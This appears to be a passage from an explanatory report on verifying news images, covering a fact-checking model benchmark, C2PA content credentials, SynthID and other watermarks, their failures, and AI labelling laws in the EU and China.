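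TRENT scored 63.1 on 557 test posts, on a scale where guessing scores about 50 and a perfect system scores 100. Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.3, Grok 4 Fast 57.7, GPT-5.4 Mini 57.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57.2, all with the same extracted evidence. TRENT's lead over Gemini could be due to chance, and TRENT had the advantage of training on similar posts. But once the evidence was ready, TRENT judged all 557 posts in under a second, while Gemini took up to 56 minutes.

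Some of the errors may be in the labels. For example, one post joked that a politician behind bulletproof glass looked frozen in an ice cube, and a note treated it as misinformation. On the 120 posts whose notes had the most support from other users, TRENT's score rose to 70.8.

Evidence is also scarce when people first see a picture. About half of the articles in the collection appeared after the post they were meant to check. When Papadopoulos and colleagues allowed only earlier articles and tested TRENT on posts newer than its training data, its score fell to 60.1.

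Unreliable pages cause another kind of error. One post mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the photograph showed a building at the University of Ottawa. The search found a heavily biased website that made the same claim about Columbia, and TRENT labeled the post correct. Removing sites with poor ratings helps, but about half of the remaining pages came from unrated sites.

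## Content credentials, watermarks and labelling rules

A provenance record could save people who check news images much of the work of tracing where an image came from, because the camera, editing program or image generator creates the record along with the file. Content credentials are signed records attached to the file, and watermarks are faint patterns hidden in its pixels.

### How a camera signs a picture

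Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera that supports the standard lists facts about each picture, such as the time of capture, and adds a cryptographic hash of the image, like the hashes that some datasets publish. It then signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. A certificate contains the matching public key and names the key's owner, and a certificate authority vouches for the certificate. The camera stores the list, signature and certificate together in the image file as a manifest.

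If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest with a new hash, a note about the crop and its own signature. The old manifest stays in the file as history.

To verify the picture, a website or program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the list. It uses the public key to confirm that the list hasn't changed since it was signed. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and has not been revoked.

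| What a forger does to a signed picture | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| changes one digit in the image | the hash does not match |
| changes the digit and the hash | the signature does not match the list |
| signs a new list with another key | the signer is not on the trusted list |
| removes the manifest | no credentials |

The last option is the easiest for the forger. Most pictures on the web have no credentials, so one more is not suspicious.

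### How SynthID marks the pixels

SynthID is Google's watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which Google had used on more than ten billion images and video frames. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder (unrelated to a vision-language model's visual encoder) slightly changes the pixels to add the mark. A second network, the decoder, later estimates whether a picture contains it. The encoder works on any finished picture, so it can also mark a real photograph that someone has edited with AI.

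The two networks train together. With f for the encoder, g for the decoder, x for a picture and τ for a random change such as a crop, training minimizes the average of

$$\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad d(x, f(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

The first term penalizes the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for finding one in an unmarked picture. The condition limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. A higher limit would make the mark easier for the decoder to detect but also easier for people to see. Training with random changes teaches the networks to produce and recognize marks that survive them.

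The decoder's score still has to become a yes or no. Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. If m of n such pictures score at least as high, the estimated chance of so high a score without a mark is

$$\frac{1 + m}{n + 1}$$

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05 percent. A detector set to allow false alarms on 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures would therefore report a mark. Comparing the picture with marked pictures in a similar way allows the detector to return no verdict in doubtful cases.

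The mark can also contain a hidden number. In SynthID-O, a variant for Google's partners, this number can be up to 136 bits long and can distinguish the companies that use the service.

### Cropping, compression and screenshots

Content credentials are easy to lose. Wu and colleagues point out that platform re-encoding, file conversion and screen capture can all strip them. A screenshot is a new file without the original's manifest. Cropping a picture in a program that does not support the standard either removes the manifest or leaves one whose hash no longer matches.

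Watermarks last longer because they are part of the image. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday changes, setting the detection threshold so that 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm. The table shows how many marks the detector found with each change at its harshest setting. WAM, a watermark from Meta's researchers, was the next best overall.

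| Change | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| compression and other loss of quality | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| rotation, cropping and other changes of geometry | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| several changes at once | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| average over all 30 changes | 99.72% | 83.37% |

These results come from the product's own developer, and the changes were not attempts to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a method published in August 2026 that removes watermarks from AI-generated images.

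An outside test of another watermark, Meta's Content Seal, had much worse results. Meta claims that the watermark survives cropping. For *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, the Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis (2026) checked 40 pictures from Meta's generator. The detector recognized all the originals but missed 22 of them (55 percent) after the journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 40 to 70 percent. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

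### Who made it, how, and whether it is true

Content credentials can identify who signed a file and how it was made. A watermark can show that a particular company's AI made or edited the file, but neither can show whether the depicted event happened.

On 7 July 2026, an X user posted a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI's checking tool found SynthID, a Google watermark that OpenAI also uses, in the picture. Payne also noticed tubes that connected to nothing and found no credible news reports of the scene. The fact-checking site Snopes also used the watermark to debunk a viral picture of McConnell in the hospital. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark in that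 picture had survived screenshots on Reddit and X.

The watermark was good evidence that the picture was fake, but not that the rumor of McConnell's illness was false. He had been in the hospital. On 12 July his office said that he had fallen, briefly lost consciousness and later developed pneumonia, and it released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility.

Some people then rejected the office's photograph as AI-generated or as an old picture from 2023, and the chatbot Grok repeated the claim that it was old. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no marks with OpenAI's and Google's tools. A real photograph would give that result, but so would a fake from another generator. Two forensic experts also found no sign of AI. The newspaper in McConnell's hand was better evidence of the date, because it matched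 the Washington Post's sports page from 12 July 2026.

Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) reports that the earliest versions of a supposed photograph of the German chancellor Friedrich Merz with Jeffrey Epstein contained a watermark from Google's AI. The case and document numbers visible on them also matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein Library. Checking those numbers would have worked even if the forger had used a generator without watermarks.

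Someone in Chongqing, China, published a fabricated video of a bridge collapse, labelled as AI-generated. Wu and colleagues cite Chinese media reports that the publisher was detained for six days over the false emergency claim. The detention shows that an accurate label did not make the post harmless, though it does not show how many viewers believed the video. The same label would fit an AI reconstruction of a real bridge collapse, so it does not help viewers tell an invented event from a real one.

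Valid credentials can accompany a false caption. If actors stage a rescue in front of a camera that signs its pictures, the manifest correctly records the camera and the time, nobody edits the file, and the verifier confirms the credentials. A caption that presents the rescue as real is still false. The same camera will also produce a validly signed photograph of a forged certificate. The credentials apply to the photograph, and only the issuer can confirm the certificate itself.

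*MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for signs of AI in a picture, compares the picture with its headline, and searches the web for evidence about the headline. The experiment shows that one of these checks cannot replace another.

| Misinformation detected | All checks | Without the picture check | Without the web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| generated or manipulated pictures | 92.0% | 56.0% | 92.0% |
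| false text | 84.3% | 80.7% | 68.7% |

The system used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and wrongly flagged 34 percent of authentic items. It also treats AI generation as a sign of misinformation, so it could reject an honestly labeled illustration of a real event.

### The camera that signed another camera's picture

Credentials can also be wrong when a trusted device signs something it should not. In 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with firmware version 2.00, which let users request a certificate from Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera.

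A user named Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure function. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the function could incorporate a picture from a camera without C2PA support. The Nikon then signed the result with a valid certificate, so Horshack could produce a false record without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key.

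Nikon released the firmware on 27 August and confirmed "a technical issue" on 4 September, according to its email to registered users, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. The company then suspended the service. Its public notice did not describe the fault, but PetaPixel wrote in *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) that Horshack's discovery almost certainly prompted the suspension.

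Later that month, Nikon revoked all the signatures issued before the suspension, so honest photographers' pictures lost their credentials along with any forgeries. Revocation also works only if the verifier checks for it. According to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, other checking sites continued to accept the wrongly signed pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) concludes that a complete solution requires changes to the checking tools.

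### Real photographs with AI marks

A photograph of a real scene can carry an AI watermark. In December 2026, people questioned a picture of the US representative Ro Khanna watching football with his father because it contained one. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) attributes the mark to digital changes made to protect the family's privacy. A version without AI edits later became available. The detector had correctly identified AI editing, which some people mistook for evidence that the scene was invented. Someone could exploit this confusion to discredit a genuine photograph by circulating a copy with a trivial AI edit.

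Detectors and the chatbots that report their results can also be wrong. Google updated its detector after Full Fact investigated five pictures that politicians insisted were not AI-made. The update suggests the detector was faulty, though the politicians may have forgotten an edit.

In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a White House picture of an activist crying during an arrest. Gemini's answer was that the picture had been manipulated with Google's AI, and The Intercept published a story. Later checks of the picture gave different results.

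Maarten Schenk of Lead Stories later found that when he uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one to the same chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, whichever came first (Schenk, 2026, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*). Google reported a fix on 16 July, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm it. The Intercept's conflicting results may have had another cause.

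### How little a missing mark proves

Suppose that a collection has 10,000 images, of which 500 are fabricated. Generators marked 60 percent of the fabricated images, 80 percent of those marks survived, and the detector makes no mistakes. It then flags

$$500 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 240$$

fabricated images and misses 260. Those 260 are among 9,760 images without a detectable mark, so the chance that one of these is fabricated is 260/9,760, or 2.7 percent. Before the check it was 5 percent. A missing mark therefore roughly halves the suspicion but does not remove it.

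| Fabricated images marked | Marks that survive | Flagged | Missed | Chance that an unflagged image is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45%, as in the Reuters test | 135 | 365 | 3.7% |
| 60% | 80% | 240 | 260 | 2.7% |
| 60% | 100% | 300 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 100% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 1.0% |

In this example, making every mark survive would catch 60 more fabrications, while marking every fabricated image would catch 160 more. But image generators can't mark fabrications they didn't produce, such as a staged photograph or a certificate typed in a word processor. A careful forger can also choose a generator that adds no mark, so deliberate forgeries may be marked less often than casual ones.

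A positive result is much more informative. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 9,500 genuine images, it will raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 240 correct flags, so 96 percent of its flags would be correct. This assumes that none of the genuine images had an AI edit like the one in the Khanna photograph.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The marks must be as effective and robust as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the input, are exempt. According to Wu and colleagues, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

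The Act separately requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. A less intrusive notice is enough for obvious art or satire. The duty does not cover personal, non-professional use, so a private person who posts a hoax for fun may be exempt. Violations of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

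The European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026, followed by guidelines on 20 July. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 of the EU AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Article 50 also covers open-source systems, although someone who runs one on their own computer may be able to skip the step that adds the mark.

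China's labeling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on generated content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Unlike Article 50, they also require platforms to check for the hidden labels. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if it detects other traces of generation. These rules concern how content was made, and the Chongqing publisher was punished for the false claim even though it had added an AI label.

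### Whether search engines, chatbots and dataset builders read the marks

Several services can read watermarks when a user asks. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains that Gemini, Google Search and the Chrome browser can check an uploaded picture for the mark. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests questions such as "Is this a real video?", but a SynthID check can only establish whether Google's AI made or edited all or part of the file. The page also states that Gemini recognizes only content from Google's tools, so a user with a picture from ChatGPT needs OpenAI's tool, even though both companies use SynthID.

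It is less clear whether chatbots check pictures they retrieve on their own. ChatGPT accepted the fake picture of a Ryanair cabin as real despite its OpenAI watermark, but Full Fact had sent only a link, so the model may never have received the image itself.

Wu and colleagues report that in May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling undisclosed synthetic videos that it detects, and that Meta uses provenance metadata for disclosures on some advertisements. These labels help viewers on the platform, but a crawler that saves only the picture and its caption may not save them.

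Gowal and colleagues predicted in 2025 that watermark decoders would increasingly run during web scraping and dataset creation. There is little public evidence that builders of open datasets do this. The steps described for WAON, the Japanese dataset, include no check for watermarks or credentials. To check for watermarks, a builder would need a decoder for each company's mark and permission to use it on hundreds of millions of images.

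Preprocessing can remove the credentials before anyone reads them. By default, img2dataset shrinks each picture and saves it as a new JPEG, which discards the manifest. A watermark is more likely to survive, but the tests with SynthID-O do not show how often it would survive this process. Dataset builders could avoid the problem by checking the credentials in the original file at download and saving the result in the dataset's table next to the image hash.

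When a model answers a question about an image, its visual encoder receives only resized pixels, so the content credentials manifest never reaches the model. The model also has not been trained to read the watermark. The system has to check the original file separately and pass the result to the model as text. In caption-based retrieval, the best time for that check is when the system adds the image to its knowledge base.

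Discarding every marked picture would remove honest illustrations and the edited photograph of Khanna from a dataset, but leave in the staged rescue and a forged sales chart drawn with ordinary software. It would be more useful to store the result of the check for marks with each picture. A caption could then identify a generated scene as an illustration, and a retrieval system could look for other evidence before using the picture.
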